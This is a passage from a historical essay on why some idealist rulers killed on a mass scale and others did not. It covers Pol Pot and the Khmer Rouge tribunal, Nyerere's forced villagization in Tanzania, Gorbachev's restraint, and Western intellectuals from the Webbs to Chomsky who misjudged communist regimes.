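Pol Pot said that he "came to carry out the struggle, not to kill people" and that his conscience was clear. He admitted the movement had made mistakes, but claimed Vietnam would have swallowed Cambodia without it. When Thayer asked if he wanted to apologise for the suffering he had caused, he looked confused, had the question repeated, and said no. He called Tuol Sleng a Vietnamese exhibition, though he admitted ordering the deaths of Vorn Vet, Hu Nim and Hou Yuon, another former member of parliament. He said they had formed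 a committee in 1976 to overthrow him. But Vorn Vet remained in the senior leadership for two more years, and by most accounts Hou Yuon had disappeared in 1975.

Pol Pot's evidence against Son Sen was that Son Sen's brother had let his daughter marry someone who worked with Hun Sen, the prime minister Pol Pot was fighting. Pol Pot regretted the deaths of the children, which he said he had not ordered. At the end of his life, he told one of his guards that he had done everything for his country.

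Pol Pot may well have believed this. He was dying and had little to gain by pretending. But he also faced a possible trial, and he lied about S-21, which he knew about at first hand. In another late interview, quoted by LA Weekly, he denied responsibility for any "practical actions" and said he had only been in charge of politics. He seems to have sincerely believed in the cause but lied about his own part in it. He died in April 1998 without standing trial for the killings.

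The tribunal began work in 2006 and convicted its first defendant, Duch, in 2010. Ieng Sary died during his trial, and the judges found Ieng Thirith unfit to stand trial because of dementia. On 16 November 2018 they sentenced Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity, war crimes and the genocide of the Vietnamese. They also convicted Nuon Chea, but not Khieu Samphan, of the genocide of the Cham, according to the Center for Justice and Accountability. The judges treated the deaths of Khmer people as crimes against humanity because, as with the kulaks, the genocide convention did not apply.

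Nuon Chea died in August 2019, before the appeal judges could hear his case. On 22 September 2022 they upheld Khieu Samphan's conviction for genocide and his life sentence but reversed some lesser findings against him. By then the tribunal had been running for sixteen years and had convicted three people.

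## Tanzania and other cases where idealists in power did not kill on a mass scale

While the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia, Tanzania's government was also moving peasants by the million. Julius Nyerere, the country's socialist president, ordered almost the whole rural population into villages between 1973 and 1976. His party allowed no rivals, and he could jail people without trial. Officials burned houses to make families leave, harvests fell, and the country ran short of food. Nobody has carefully counted the deaths, but historians describe individual cases rather than thousands, and no mass famine followed.

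### Nyerere and the Arusha Declaration

Nyerere, a former schoolteacher, led the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), which won 70 of 71 seats in the 1960 election and took Tanganyika to independence from Britain the next year with hardly any violence. Tanganyika united with Zanzibar in 1964 to form Tanzania. Nyerere's sincerity is easier to establish than Stalin's. Weeks after independence he resigned as prime minister and spent most of 1962 organising the party in the villages, and in 1966 he cut his salary by a fifth. Spalding (1996), in *The Tanzanian peasant and Ujamaa*, counts many of his policies as failures but notes that people at home and abroad still revered him for his integrity.

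In a 1962 pamphlet, Nyerere called his programme *ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood". He argued that African villagers had traditionally shared land and work, so socialism meant extending the family to the whole nation. He rejected both capitalism and any socialism built on "a philosophy of inevitable conflict between man and man". *Self-Reliance and the State* (Lal, 2014) calls ujamaa perhaps the most ambitious and sustained version of African socialism.

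On 5 February 1967 Nyerere set out the policy in a manifesto, the Arusha Declaration. Lal describes it as basing development on collective hard work, a transformation of farming and opposition to colonialism. The government nationalised the banks and the largest industries. It also barred party leaders and senior officials from owning company shares, renting out houses or drawing a second salary. Many officials resented these rules, which a party of careerists would hardly have imposed on itself.

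Nyerere also had the legal means to rule by fear. The Preventive Detention Act of 1962 let him imprison without trial anyone he considered a danger to public order. From 1965 TANU was the only legal party on the mainland, though voters could choose between two TANU candidates and threw out several ministers that year. According to Retrospect Journal's *Legacies of Ujamaa*, the government shut down newspapers that opposed ujamaa and imprisoned or exiled some critics.

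### Villagization by order

At first peasants were supposed to join the new villages by choice. Nyerere wrote in 1968 that "no one can be forced into an Ujamaa village". Farmers in Ruvuma, in the south, had set up communal villages on their own initiative, and Nyerere had admired them. But the party distrusted such independence, and in 1969 its central committee banned the farmers' association, which it did not control.

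By 1973 only about one in seven Tanzanians lived in an ujamaa village. Accounts differ on when compulsion began. African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020) dates it to 1972. KAWA's *Ujamaa Policy* dates Nyerere's announcement, "To live in villages is an order", to 6 November 1973, but says over-zealous local officials had already begun moving families. Nyerere said he could not force people to be socialists, but his government could make sure everyone lived in a village. This technically kept his earlier promise, since the new villages did not have to farm communally.

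In *Tanzania*, Mapolu describes how the government moved millions of people across the mainland from small, isolated groups of households into large villages in a relatively short time. Militia and officials loaded families onto lorries, often with little notice, and burned homes and sometimes whole villages so that nobody could return. In a study of Iringa, historically the country's bread basket, Nindi blames haste and a "bureaucratic authoritarianism" that ignored local conditions and economic damage.

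The political scientist James Scott estimates in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that at least five million Tanzanians were forced to move. African Arguments reports estimates that 80 to 90 percent of rural Tanzanians ended up in ujamaa villages, which would be well over ten million people. The two figures are compatible because officials often declared an existing settlement to be a village without moving anyone.

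Scott compares Tanzania with Soviet collectivization and explains such disasters by four things found together:

1. The state wants to simplify society so that it can see and manage it, for example by lining up houses along a road.
2. Its leaders have excessive confidence in scientific planning, which Scott calls high modernism.
3. The state is willing to use force.
4. Society is too weak to resist.

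He thinks Tanzania suffered less because its government was less ruthless than Stalin's and too weak to make peasants obey once they had moved.

The political scientist Leander Schneider doubts that confidence in science was the main problem. Officials built villages hurriedly and with too little planning, often without checking for water or good soil. In *Government of Development* (2014), he blames the habit, shared by Nyerere and his officials, of treating peasants as people who did not know what was good for them. Bjerk (2016) titled his review of the book *Why Good Administrators Embrace Bad Ideas*, which states the problem fairly. In his Jacobin article *How Socialism in the Villages Went Wrong* (2024), Schneider contrasts Nyerere with doctrinaire Marxists, who saw a peasant society as an obstacle to socialism.

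Lal objects to treating Tanzania as a standard case of an overbearing state. She stresses that villagization began as a call for volunteers, and her *African Socialism in Postcolonial Tanzania* describes how leaders and villagers imagined ujamaa, without assuming that it had to fail. She is right that many Tanzanians wanted the schools, clinics and clean water that the villages were supposed to provide. But Schneider's evidence shows that compulsion began early and grew out of the leaders' belief that they knew what peasants needed. By 1969 the government had closed down the villages that peasants ran for themselves.

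### Poor harvests without a famine

Farmers lost planting time when they moved, and many ended up far from their fields. Scott reports that about 60 percent of the new villages were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation. The plan for 1976 to 1981 called for cashew production to grow 14.2 percent a year, but production fell 6.9 percent a year. Drought struck in 1974, and oil prices had risen steeply. Nobody has separated the effects of drought from those of villagization as carefully as Markevich and colleagues separated the causes of death in Ukraine.

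The Tanzanian government responded by importing food, spending about 1.2 billion shillings between 1973 and 1975. Nyerere reckoned that this would have bought a cow for every family in the country. The government used up most of its foreign currency and turned to donors for grain and loans. The Soviet government, by contrast, was still exporting grain in the winter of 1932–33.

The government had also abruptly given up collective farming by then, after pushing communal fields hard from 1970 until early 1973, so most families in the new villages grew food on their own plots. State agencies had a monopoly on buying grain but paid too little to attract much of it, so farmers ate their crop or sold it illegally. The worst famines in the Soviet Union and China came from taking grain from the people who grew it, and Tanzania did not do this on any comparable scale.

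### Why few people died

The most important reason Tanzania avoided mass killing is probably that its socialism had no class enemy. Ujamaa treated society as a family, so officials could bully a peasant who refused to move, but his refusal did not make him an agent of the bourgeoisie. Officials did complain about "kulaks" in Iringa, and on Christmas Day 1971 a prosperous maize farmer there, Saidi Mwamwindi, shot dead the regional commissioner, who was promoting ujamaa. A court convicted Mwamwindi of murder and he was hanged. Nyerere did not use the killing to hunt for accomplices among larger farmers, as Stalin had used Kirov's murder against his rivals.

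According to Gerlach, in *Tanzania*, people who owned more land before villagization still owned more afterwards, and old elites took over the village administrations and obstructed collective work. Some Marxists at the University of Dar es Salaam complained that Nyerere ignored class struggle. In 1970 the government banned the student magazine that had published Issa Shivji's essay on the subject, though Shivji went on to teach law at the university for decades.

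The weakness of the Tanzanian state also helps explain why it did not kill on a mass scale. In 1977 Nyerere answered his critics by saying that Tanzania had neither the capacity nor the desire to move eleven million people by force. The claim about capacity is believable, since his small army had mutinied in January 1964 and he had needed British troops to put the mutiny down. But a weak state can still kill on a mass scale, as Cambodia's did under the Khmer Rouge, when the country was in ruins.

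The role of donors is harder to judge. Aid funded much of Tanzania's development spending, and foreign aid workers and researchers lived in the countryside, so the government could hardly have hidden a famine. But donors did not stop villagization, and the World Bank had favoured moving farmers into villages since the early 1960s.

Donors can do little to restrain a government with other priorities, as in Ethiopia. Its Marxist-Leninist military rulers, the Derg, moved about 600,000 people from the north to the south-west between 1984 and 1986, during a famine, while Western donors were sending large amounts of food. Officials used some of the food to lure people to the assembly points. At least 50,000 of those moved died, by common estimates, and the government expelled the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières for protesting. Ethiopia was as poor as Tanzania and as dependent on foreign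 food, but its rulers were fighting rebels in the north and had killed tens of thousands of political opponents in the Red Terror a few years earlier.

The remaining explanation is Nyerere's character. He jailed some of his party's founders but did not kill them. Bibi Titi Mohamed, who had done more than anyone to bring women into TANU, received a life sentence for treason in 1970, and he pardoned her two years later. Under Stalin, a minister was in more danger for arresting too few people than for mistreating prisoners, but in Tanzania the minister responsible, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, resigned after prisoners died under police interrogation in the north-west in 1976. Courts later convicted some of the officers.

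In 1969 Nyerere sent two former ministers, Abdullah Kassim Hanga and Othman Shariff, back to Zanzibar, which still had its own revolutionary government. That government executed them. Thousands of people, mostly Arabs, had died in the revolution there in 1964, before the union. Nyerere mostly left the islands alone to preserve the union, so his moral limits were weaker where enforcing them would have threatened it.

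Nyerere was better than most rulers at admitting failure, though he was slow to do it. In 1977 he wrote that Tanzania was "certainly neither socialist nor self-reliant". In 1984 he said that abolishing local government and the farmers' cooperatives had been a mistake, and that "we were impatient and ignorant". He did not say the same of villagization, and blamed its excesses on individual officials, as Stalin had done with collectivization in 1930. His quick response to the food shortage saved lives. He left the presidency in 1985, and his successor, Mwinyi, abandoned much of the economic programme.

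### Gorbachev and the use of force, 1989–91

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985, had far greater means of coercion than Nyerere, including some four million soldiers. In his memoirs he recalls that three of his father's siblings starved to death in 1933 and that the police arrested both his grandfathers. He still joined the party as a student. In power he studied Lenin's last writings for a way to renew socialism, and saw the New Economic Policy as a model.

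Mikhail Gorbachev seems to have been a sincere communist, but his beliefs changed in office. Archie Brown argues in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) that by the end of the 1980s Gorbachev was closer to a western European social democrat than to a Leninist. This makes him a poor example of a utopian who kept his doctrine and still refused to kill for it.

In 1989 the communist governments of eastern Europe fell one after another while several hundred thousand Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. At home he was less consistent. Soldiers killed civilians in three cities whose people were demanding independence:

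- In Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, troops attacked a peaceful crowd on 9 April 1989 with gas and sharpened spades, and about 20 people died. The Georgian party leaders had asked for the troops. Gorbachev had returned from abroad two days earlier and said he had wanted a political settlement.
- In Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, the army killed more than 130 people in January 1990. Gorbachev signed the state of emergency himself. Mobs had murdered about 90 Armenians in the preceding days, but the killing had largely stopped when the troops arrived, and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, said their purpose was to keep the nationalists from taking power.
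- In Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, 14 people died when troops stormed the television tower on 13 January 1991. Gorbachev had sent the Lithuanians an ultimatum three days earlier, but denied ordering the attack. Historians have found no written order.

Baku is the hardest to excuse because Gorbachev signed the decree. He reportedly called it the greatest mistake of his career. In Vilnius, he seems to have wanted the result but not the responsibility. In each case, though, he drew back after the killings, whereas Lenin had complained to the Penza communists that they were not doing enough. The three attacks killed fewer than 200 people in a country of almost 290 million.

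Fear of losing Western loans may have contributed to Gorbachev's restraint, since the Soviet economy was collapsing and he needed credit. After Tbilisi his generals also became reluctant to act without written orders. William Taubman, in *Gorbachev: His Life and Times* (2017), gives more weight to his personal aversion to violence. This fits his behaviour in August 1991, when Yazov and other officials planning a coup asked him to declare a state of emergency. He refused, although agreeing could have saved his position. They held him at his villa in Crimea but lost their nerve within three days, and the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of the year.

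People also died because Gorbachev was reluctant to use force. Soviet troops were slow to protect the Armenians of Baku, and hundreds of people died in ethnic violence elsewhere in the country while his government hesitated.

### Communist states without mass killing

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino observed that most communist states never committed mass killing, which he defines in *Final Solutions* as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. He sees it as a strategy that leaders adopt to achieve their most important goals or counter threats to their power. In his account, communist leaders were most likely to adopt it when they tried to quickly strip huge numbers of people of their property and way of life, above all by collectivizing agriculture.

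Poland fits this explanation. Its communists began collectivizing farms in 1948 but went slowly. In 1956 Władysław Gomułka, who had spent three years in his own party's custody, became leader and let peasants leave the collective farms. Most of the farms dissolved within months, and Polish farming remained largely private until the party lost power in 1989. Gomułka was still willing to use force, and in December 1970 his government shot dead more than 40 striking workers on the Baltic coast.

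Cuba fits less well, because Fidel Castro quickly took over most of the land. His government shot perhaps several thousand political opponents, but it also let hundreds of thousands of people leave for the United States. Emigration removed many of the people Stalin would have deported or killed.

A fixed threshold of 50,000 deaths favors small countries. To reach it, Cuba would have had to kill about one person in 140 in the early 1960s, and China only about one in 13,000. Some governments that Valentino's definition leaves out may therefore have been more dangerous to their citizens than some it includes. Even so, Poland and Cuba killed a far smaller share of their people than Cambodia did, and the broad finding still holds that parties with Marxist-Leninist beliefs that ruled alone did not usually kill on that scale.

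### African governments that stepped back

Research on genocide has mostly asked why governments kill. In *Retreating from the Brink* (2012), the political scientist Scott Straus argues that this research lacks a good explanation of why, among countries with similar risks of mass violence, some escalate and others do not. He compared Rwanda and Sudan, where governments committed mass violence, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, where governments also faced armed conflicts but did not commit it.

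The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Killing Campaigns* summarises his three main findings. Leaders are more willing to use mass violence, and the public more willing to accept it, when they see a serious threat in war. The stories leaders tell about whom the nation belongs to, which he calls "founding narratives", influence the strategies they choose. Some economies also give rulers a reason for moderation. Côte d'Ivoire, for example, depended on exports of cocoa that immigrants and northerners helped to grow, so a campaign to destroy those groups would have ruined the state's income.

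The reasoning here could be circular, since after a genocide it is easy to find a hateful story that led to it. Straus guards against this by reading speeches that presidents made long before the crises. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who led Côte d'Ivoire for 33 years, had preached dialogue between ethnic groups since the 1960s. He was a wealthy planter with no utopian plan, so the country's restraint did not depend on idealism.

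The Globalist names Nyerere alongside Nelson Mandela as a leader who promoted this kind of inclusive national story. Tanzania is not one of Straus's five main cases, but his findings fit it. "Familyhood" included everyone on the mainland in the nation, and Nyerere faced no civil war while he was moving the peasants. His record therefore does not show what he would have done under the pressures Lenin faced in 1918. Tanzania had both peaceful conditions and a tolerant doctrine, so this one case is not enough to separate their effects.

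### The selection problem

In *Making and Unmaking Nations*, a discussion of Straus's book, Staniland points out that existing theories heavily overpredict genocide and that much of the research does not systematically study "noncases". Lists of utopian rulers also neglect noncases. An averted famine leaves much less to write about than one with archives and survivors, so the idealists who come to mind are mostly the ones who killed.

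Another kind of selection affects who becomes a ruler. If only ruthless people can win absolute power, few restrained idealists will have held it, however common they were among revolutionaries. Russia in 1917 may be an example. The government that followed the Tsar abolished the death penalty in March. The socialist Alexander Kerensky brought it back for soldiers at the front in July, and in October he lost power to the Bolsheviks, whose leader, Lenin, already thought firing squads indispensable. The winners in China and Cambodia had also fought for years, and people who refused to kill were unlikely to rise to the top. Nyerere and Gorbachev did not have to take power by force, since Nyerere won an election that the British had organised and Gorbachev was promoted within an established party.

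There is less support for the idea that restrained idealists win power and then lose it. Gorbachev did lose power, while the Chinese party still rules after its government killed hundreds of protesters, and possibly many more, in Beijing in June 1989. Xi Jinping reportedly told officials in 2012 that the Soviet party fell because nobody had been man enough to resist. But Nyerere governed for 24 years and chose when to leave, and the Polish party ruled for 33 years after giving up its collective farms. Gomułka himself lost power within days of the Baltic shootings.

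The rulers who lasted kept their police and censors and arrested their critics. Gorbachev dismantled much of this apparatus, and he lost power because his restraint went much further than refusing to kill hundreds of thousands of people. Nyerere and the Poles also refused to kill on that scale, and they lost nothing by it. Such killing sometimes weakened the rulers who did it, as the purge of the Eastern Zone weakened the Khmer Rouge.

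## Western intellectuals who praised these governments

Stalin and Mao got much of their bad news from officials who feared them, and admitting that it was true would have put their power at risk. Their Western admirers, by contrast, could read any newspaper, talk to refugees and change their minds without risking arrest, so conviction is the obvious explanation when they still misjudged these governments. A few of them did have something to protect, however, so their cases are weaker evidence of what conviction can do by itself.

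### The Webbs, Shaw and Duranty on the Soviet Union

Sidney and Beatrice Webb came to admire the Soviet government, although they had led the Fabian Society, which hoped to reach socialism by gradual reform. They had also helped found the London School of Economics, and Sidney had sat in two Labour cabinets. Reisman (2022), in *Soviet Communism*, says they were sceptical of the Bolsheviks at first. He attributes their conversion, around 1930, to disappointment with the Labour Party and doubt that markets could restore full employment. They admired what they took to be government by self-effacing experts, roughly what Fabians wanted for Britain.

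The Webbs had made up their minds about the Soviet Union before they visited it in 1932 and 1934. Their book, *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?*, came out in November 1935 and was more than 1,000 pages long. According to *Fabianisme et communisme*, they later removed the question mark from the title. An advertisement for the book in *Is Soviet Communism a New Civilisation?* (1936), a pamphlet reprint of its last chapter, describes the Communist Party as an organised "Vocation of Leadership", which puts Lenin's idea of a vanguard party in the language of the British civil service. The Webbs also denied that the country was under a dictatorship, according to a London report in Papers Past's *Intensive Survey Of Modern Russia*.

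Sidney and Beatrice Webb discussed the reports of famine in *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?* (1935). They concluded that some regions had had poor harvests, largely because peasants had refused to sow and reap properly. Stalin had privately given the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov much the same explanation in 1933. The Webbs also admired the strength of will of the leaders who decided to eliminate the kulaks as a class. More reports of starvation would probably not have changed the Webbs' minds, since they could have blamed the peasants for that too.

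*The Empirical Society*, a 1935 review in The Spectator, praised the Webbs for portraying the Soviet Union as a rational society instead of a ruthless dictatorship. One of the most hostile reviews, the World Socialist Movement's *Soviet Capitalism*, came from the left. Its reviewer refused to join the "chorus of flattering praise" and remarked that even Stalin had not yet dared to claim that Russia had achieved communism.

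George Bernard Shaw, the playwright and the Webbs' old Fabian ally, celebrated his seventy-fifth birthday in Moscow in 1931 and talked with Stalin for more than two hours. He liked to say that he had thrown his food supplies out of the train window because he knew he would not need them. On 2 March 1933 the *Manchester Guardian* printed a letter from Shaw and twenty other recent visitors, who called accounts of slavery and starvation in Russia offensive and ridiculous. Shaw also praised Mussolini, and in the preface to his play *On the Rocks* (1933) he argued that governments should put extermination on a scientific basis, so he might have admired Stalin's government even if he had believed the reports.

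Walter Duranty, the Moscow correspondent of the *New York Times*, is the least convincing example of a sincere admirer. He was not a communist. He had written in print that there was no actual starvation, only widespread deaths from "diseases due to malnutrition", but in September 1933 he told British diplomats that as many as ten million people might have died, directly or indirectly, from lack of food. He also depended on the Soviet government for his visa and his access to officials, and his reporting from Moscow had won him a Pulitzer Prize in 1932.

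### Gareth Jones and Malcolm Muggeridge

Duranty was trying to discredit Gareth Jones, a young Welsh journalist who spoke Russian and had advised the former prime minister David Lloyd George on foreign affairs. In March 1933 Jones left his train in northern Ukraine and walked alone from village to village, sleeping in peasants' cottages. On 29 March he told reporters in Berlin that everywhere he had heard the cry, "There is no bread. We are dying." Duranty's denial appeared two days later. Jones replied that censorship had made the Moscow correspondents masters of euphemism, who called famine a "food shortage".

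Eugene Lyons, then an American correspondent in Moscow, admitted in *Assignment in Utopia* (1937) that he and his colleagues had agreed to contradict Jones. They needed the censors' goodwill to cover the trial of some British engineers. Historians have questioned parts of his story, but he had little reason to make up something that disgraced him. The Soviet government banned Jones from the country, and bandits killed him in China in 1935.

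Malcolm Muggeridge, who had married Beatrice Webb's niece, moved to Moscow in 1932 as a correspondent for the *Manchester Guardian*. He believed in the Soviet system and thought he might settle in Moscow for good. Early in 1933 he travelled without permission through Ukraine and the North Caucasus, and he sent his eyewitness reports of the famine out in the British diplomatic bag to avoid the censor. The newspaper printed them, cut and unsigned, in the last week of March, the same month in which it printed Shaw's denial. Beatrice Webb thought his denunciations were hysterical.

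### Admirers of the Cultural Revolution

By the 1960s few Western intellectuals still admired the Soviet Union, but some transferred their hopes to China. Mao's theory that a new ruling class could form under socialism appealed to people who thought one had already formed in Russia, and they could see the Cultural Revolution as a cure.

Joan Robinson, a leading economist of her generation who had worked closely with John Maynard Keynes at Cambridge, visited China in November 1967, during the factional fighting. She published *The Cultural Revolution in China* in 1969. Much of the book consists of party documents and the account that Mao's supporters in Shanghai gave her. She presented the movement as a popular revolt against officials drifting towards privilege, but the authorities, not the rebels, did most of the killing.

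Robinson did not speak Chinese, but John King Fairbank, the leading American historian of China, had lived there and read the language well. After a visit in 1972, he also praised the Maoist revolution, writing that it was on the whole the best thing to happen to the Chinese people in centuries. He later revised this view in print.

Pierre Ryckmans, a Belgian scholar of Chinese art, studied the Cultural Revolution from Hong Kong in the late 1960s, without entering mainland China. He read the Chinese press and spoke to refugees, while the bodies of people killed in southern China floated down the Pearl River. In *The Chairman's New Clothes* (1971), written under the name Simon Leys, he described the Cultural Revolution as a struggle for power disguised as a popular revolt. French admirers of Mao dismissed his account as Hong Kong gossip. That year Maria Antonietta Macciocchi, an Italian communist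 politician, published an admiring account of a tour of China that became much better known than his book. In 1983 Leys confronted her on French television and said that her book was either stupid or a fraud.

Leys relied partly on refugees, whom Mao's admirers distrusted, and on official Chinese newspapers, a source the admirers had good reason to accept. The papers were full of threats and denunciations, which he took seriously as evidence of what was happening to the people denounced.

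### Malcolm Caldwell and Gunnar Bergström in Cambodia

Malcolm Caldwell taught economic history at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. He thought poor countries should withdraw from the world market and grow their own food, so Democratic Kampuchea seemed to be carrying out his programme. In 1978 he defended its government in the British press and doubted the reports of mass killing.

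In December 1978 the Khmer Rouge invited the British academic Malcolm Caldwell to Cambodia with two American journalists, Elizabeth Becker and Richard Dudman. On 22 December he spoke privately with Pol Pot about agriculture and came back delighted. Gunmen killed him in the guesthouse that night. Interrogators at the S-21 prison soon had guards confess to a plot to embarrass the regime, but these confessions are as unreliable as the others obtained there under torture. Nobody has established who ordered the murder. The Vietnamese army began its full invasion three days later.

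Gunnar Bergström headed a Swedish association for friendship with Kampuchea. In August 1978 he and three other members spent two weeks touring factories, hospitals and cooperatives, and dined with Pol Pot. He had heard the refugees' stories but thought them exaggerated or invented, and what his hosts chose to show him seemed to confirm this. After the regime fell he came to accept that the refugees had told the truth. In November 2008 he went back to Cambodia, exhibited his photographs from the tour with comments on how he had misread them, and apologised to survivors.

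One of his companions, the writer Jan Myrdal, had already praised Mao's China in several books. Myrdal lived until 2020 and never apologised, although both men had access to the same evidence in later life.

### What Chomsky and Herman wrote

Noam Chomsky, the American linguist, and Edward Herman, a professor of finance, had both opposed the Vietnam War. Neither visited Democratic Kampuchea or campaigned for its government, and they wrote mainly about the American press. But critics often list them with Caldwell, and the dispute has continued since the regime fell.

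Chomsky and Herman (1977), in *Distortions at Fourth Hand*, reviewed three books:

- *Cambodia: Starvation and Revolution*, by George Hildebrand and Gareth Porter, who blamed the American war for Cambodia's hunger and praised the Khmer Rouge's response. The reviewers called it "carefully documented".
- *Murder of a Gentle Land*, by the *Reader's Digest* writers John Barron and Anthony Paul, who estimated that the regime had caused at least 1.2 million deaths. The reviewers called it "a third-rate propaganda tract".
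- *Cambodia: Year Zero*, by François Ponchaud, a French priest who had lived in Cambodia for ten years and interviewed refugees. The reviewers called it "serious and worth reading", but careless with quotations and numbers.

They argued that American newspapers exaggerated communist atrocities and ignored what American bombing had done to Cambodia. Some of their examples were good. The *Washington Post* had printed photographs of forced labour, supposedly smuggled out of Cambodia, although a Bangkok newspaper had questioned them a year earlier and a Thai intelligence officer had reportedly admitted staging them. Jean Lacouture, a French journalist, had attributed a quotation to a Khmer Rouge newspaper in a widely cited review of Ponchaud's book, but conceded in corrections printed by *The New York Review of Books* that the newspaper was Thai.

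Chomsky and Herman argued that Cambodian refugees' reports deserved serious consideration, but that refugees had a "vested interest in reporting atrocities" when Westerners or Thais questioned them. They cited specialists who thought executions numbered at most in the thousands. They said they did not claim to know the truth, but suggested that Cambodia might be closer to France after its liberation in 1944, when the French killed thousands of collaborators, than to Nazi Germany.

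Chomsky and Herman (1979) argued in *After the Cataclysm* that Western intellectuals mostly repeat their own government's propaganda, including tales "real or fabricated" about its enemies. They compared Cambodia with East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975 with American support. Newspapers had largely ignored the mass killing there. Chomsky and Herman called the record of atrocities in Cambodia "substantial and often gruesome", and accepted that the most extreme condemnations might prove correct. They also wrote that the evacuation of Phnom Penh might have saved many lives.

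### The charges and the replies

In his undergraduate thesis, *The Khmer Rouge Canon 1975-1979* (1995), Sophal Ear, a political scientist whose family fled Cambodia when he was a child, accuses some Western intellectuals of using disclaimers as cover for defending the regime. He argues that they demanded proof that its leaders had planned the atrocities, even though refugees were almost the only witnesses because the regime admitted only invited visitors. He also says they blamed America for any starvation while crediting the evacuation of the cities with preventing it.

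Ponchaud had anticipated the objection about refugees. He distrusted the accounts of the wealthy and the French-speaking, who had lost most, and relied on those of peasants, labourers and private soldiers. He asked Chomsky in a letter how many Khmer refugees he had interviewed, "where, when, in which language?"

In *Averaging Wrong Answers*, Bruce Sharp, who runs a website on Cambodia, checked the last fifty footnotes of the book by Hildebrand and Porter that Chomsky and Herman had praised. He found 43 about the Khmer Rouge government, of which 33 went back to the Khmer Rouge and six to the news agency of their ally, China. Sharp also quotes Chomsky's 1972 introduction to a book Caldwell had co-written. In the introduction, Chomsky reported the view of "some observers" that the American attack might have prepared the ground for an era of economic development and social justice.

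In *Chomsky on Cambodia* (1984), one of his many replies to critics, Chomsky pointed out that he had praised Ponchaud's book and that Ponchaud had thanked him in the American edition. He and Herman had also questioned Ponchaud's figure for deaths from American bombing as too high, and in *The Cambodia Industry* he notes that none of his critics ever complained about that. Their questioning of the bombing figure is a fair answer to the charge that he checked only claims against communists.

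Chomsky is less convincing on Hildebrand and Porter's book. He says it covered the period before the Khmer Rouge victory and a few weeks after. But in 1977 he and Herman recommended it for its account of the revolutionaries' "programs and policies", the part that rests on Khmer Rouge sources.

Albert, the editor of a left-wing magazine that published Chomsky, argues that nobody can fairly judge a claim made in 1977 by later evidence. Much of the worst killing, including the purge of the Eastern Zone, had not yet happened. *Pol Pot and the Left*, the critical editorial he was answering, grants that Chomsky and Herman had reason to be sceptical after twenty years of official lies about Indochina. But, as Sharp objects on the Mekong Network, evidence can be strong without being irrefutable, and refugees from different parts of the country who had never met were describing the same things.

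When Lacouture suggested that the exact number of victims hardly mattered, Chomsky and Herman answered that a factor of 100 was important. The French killed roughly 10,000 people in their purge of collaborators. Heuveline's middle estimate of violent deaths in Cambodia over the whole period of Khmer Rouge rule is about a hundred times that.

Chomsky no longer doubts the atrocities. In a 1993 documentary he called Pol Pot's rule "the great act of genocide in the modern period". But he told Stuart Alan Becker (2010), in *Noam Chomsky Maintains the Rage*, that nobody had found even a misplaced comma in the 1979 chapter he wrote with Herman. Ear and Cain replied, in *Chomsky should listen to his own advice and admit errors*, by citing the chapter's suggestion that a future study might find that Khmer Rouge programmes had "elicited a positive response". Chomsky and Herman can say they only raised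 this as a possibility.

Noam Chomsky and Edward Herman were right about particular mistakes in the press and badly wrong in their guess about Cambodia. They can fairly be criticized for examining the refugees' evidence much more severely than the regime's because the refugees' accounts were useful to the US government, which the two men had good reason to distrust. The charge that they supported Pol Pot goes too far.

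### Hollander's explanation and its critics

The best-known general explanation is *Political Pilgrims* (1981) by Paul Hollander, a sociologist who had fled Hungary after the Soviet invasion of 1956. He studied Western intellectuals who travelled to the Soviet Union, China and Cuba. He thought they were estranged from their own societies, which they saw as unjust and purposeless, and went looking for a better one. Admiration therefore peaked when the West was doing badly, during the Depression and the Vietnam War.

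Host governments also influenced visitors through what Hollander called the techniques of hospitality. They chose which factories and prisons visitors saw, and they flattered writers whom governments at home ignored. Visitors also judged the same thing differently depending on the setting, which Hollander called contextual redefinition. For example, they saw hard manual work as degrading under capitalism but noble in a country that seemed to have a purpose.

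Critics objected that Hollander treated political opinions as symptoms of estrangement. Someone who turned against capitalism in 1932, when millions were out of work, may have been responding reasonably to the evidence and then drawn the wrong conclusion about Russia. Hollander also chose people because they had written admiring accounts, so his book cannot show how many estranged intellectuals visited these countries and were not deceived. In *Showcasing the Great Experiment* (2012), the historian Michael David-Fox used the files of the Soviet agency that hosted foreign visitors and found a wider range of opinion among them. Some were doubtful, and some praised in public what they criticised in private.

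Guided tours seem to have strengthened beliefs more often than they created them. The Webbs and Bergström were sympathetic before they left home. Muggeridge was too, but he lost his faith when he left Moscow and visited the villages.

Discounting refugees' testimony was a more respectable error. People who flee a country are not a random sample of its population, and British newspapers had printed invented stories of German atrocities during the First World War. Readers who remembered this had some reason for caution in 1933. But a careful sceptic could have corrected for the bias, as Ponchaud tried to do. Many sympathisers instead set the testimony aside and accepted official figures from governments that had a stronger motive to lie than the refugees did.

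Recanting was hard even for people who had no police to fear. It meant admitting that they had helped a murderous government, and it handed a victory to their political opponents. Lacouture had supported the Khmer Rouge during the war, and in 1978 he wrote of his shame at having contributed, however slightly, to their victory. He also accused Chomsky by name and lost him as an ally. Being wrong did the admirers much less harm, since the people who died of these policies lived thousands of miles away. The admirers did not face the pressures that corrupted the rulers, but they also had no practical need to be right.

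### Bertrand Russell in Russia, 1920

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had as much reason as the Webbs to be estranged from his own society, since the British government had imprisoned him in 1918 for writing against the war. He travelled to Russia in May 1920 alongside a Labour delegation. He spoke no Russian and took much the same guided tour as other visitors, including a steamer trip down the Volga. He went as a sympathiser and, by his own description, a communist.

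Bertrand Russell spent an hour with Lenin in 1920. He found him honest, brave and entirely without self-importance, and compared his faith in Marx to a religious believer's. Lenin's sincerity worried him more than hypocrisy would have. In *The Practice and Theory of Bolshevism*, published later that year, Russell wrote that "contact with those who have no doubts has intensified a thousandfold my own doubts". He still thought communism desirable, but he objected to holding any creed so firmly that its believers would inflict widespread misery for it. He also expected that a small group with absolute power would come to like the power for its own sake.

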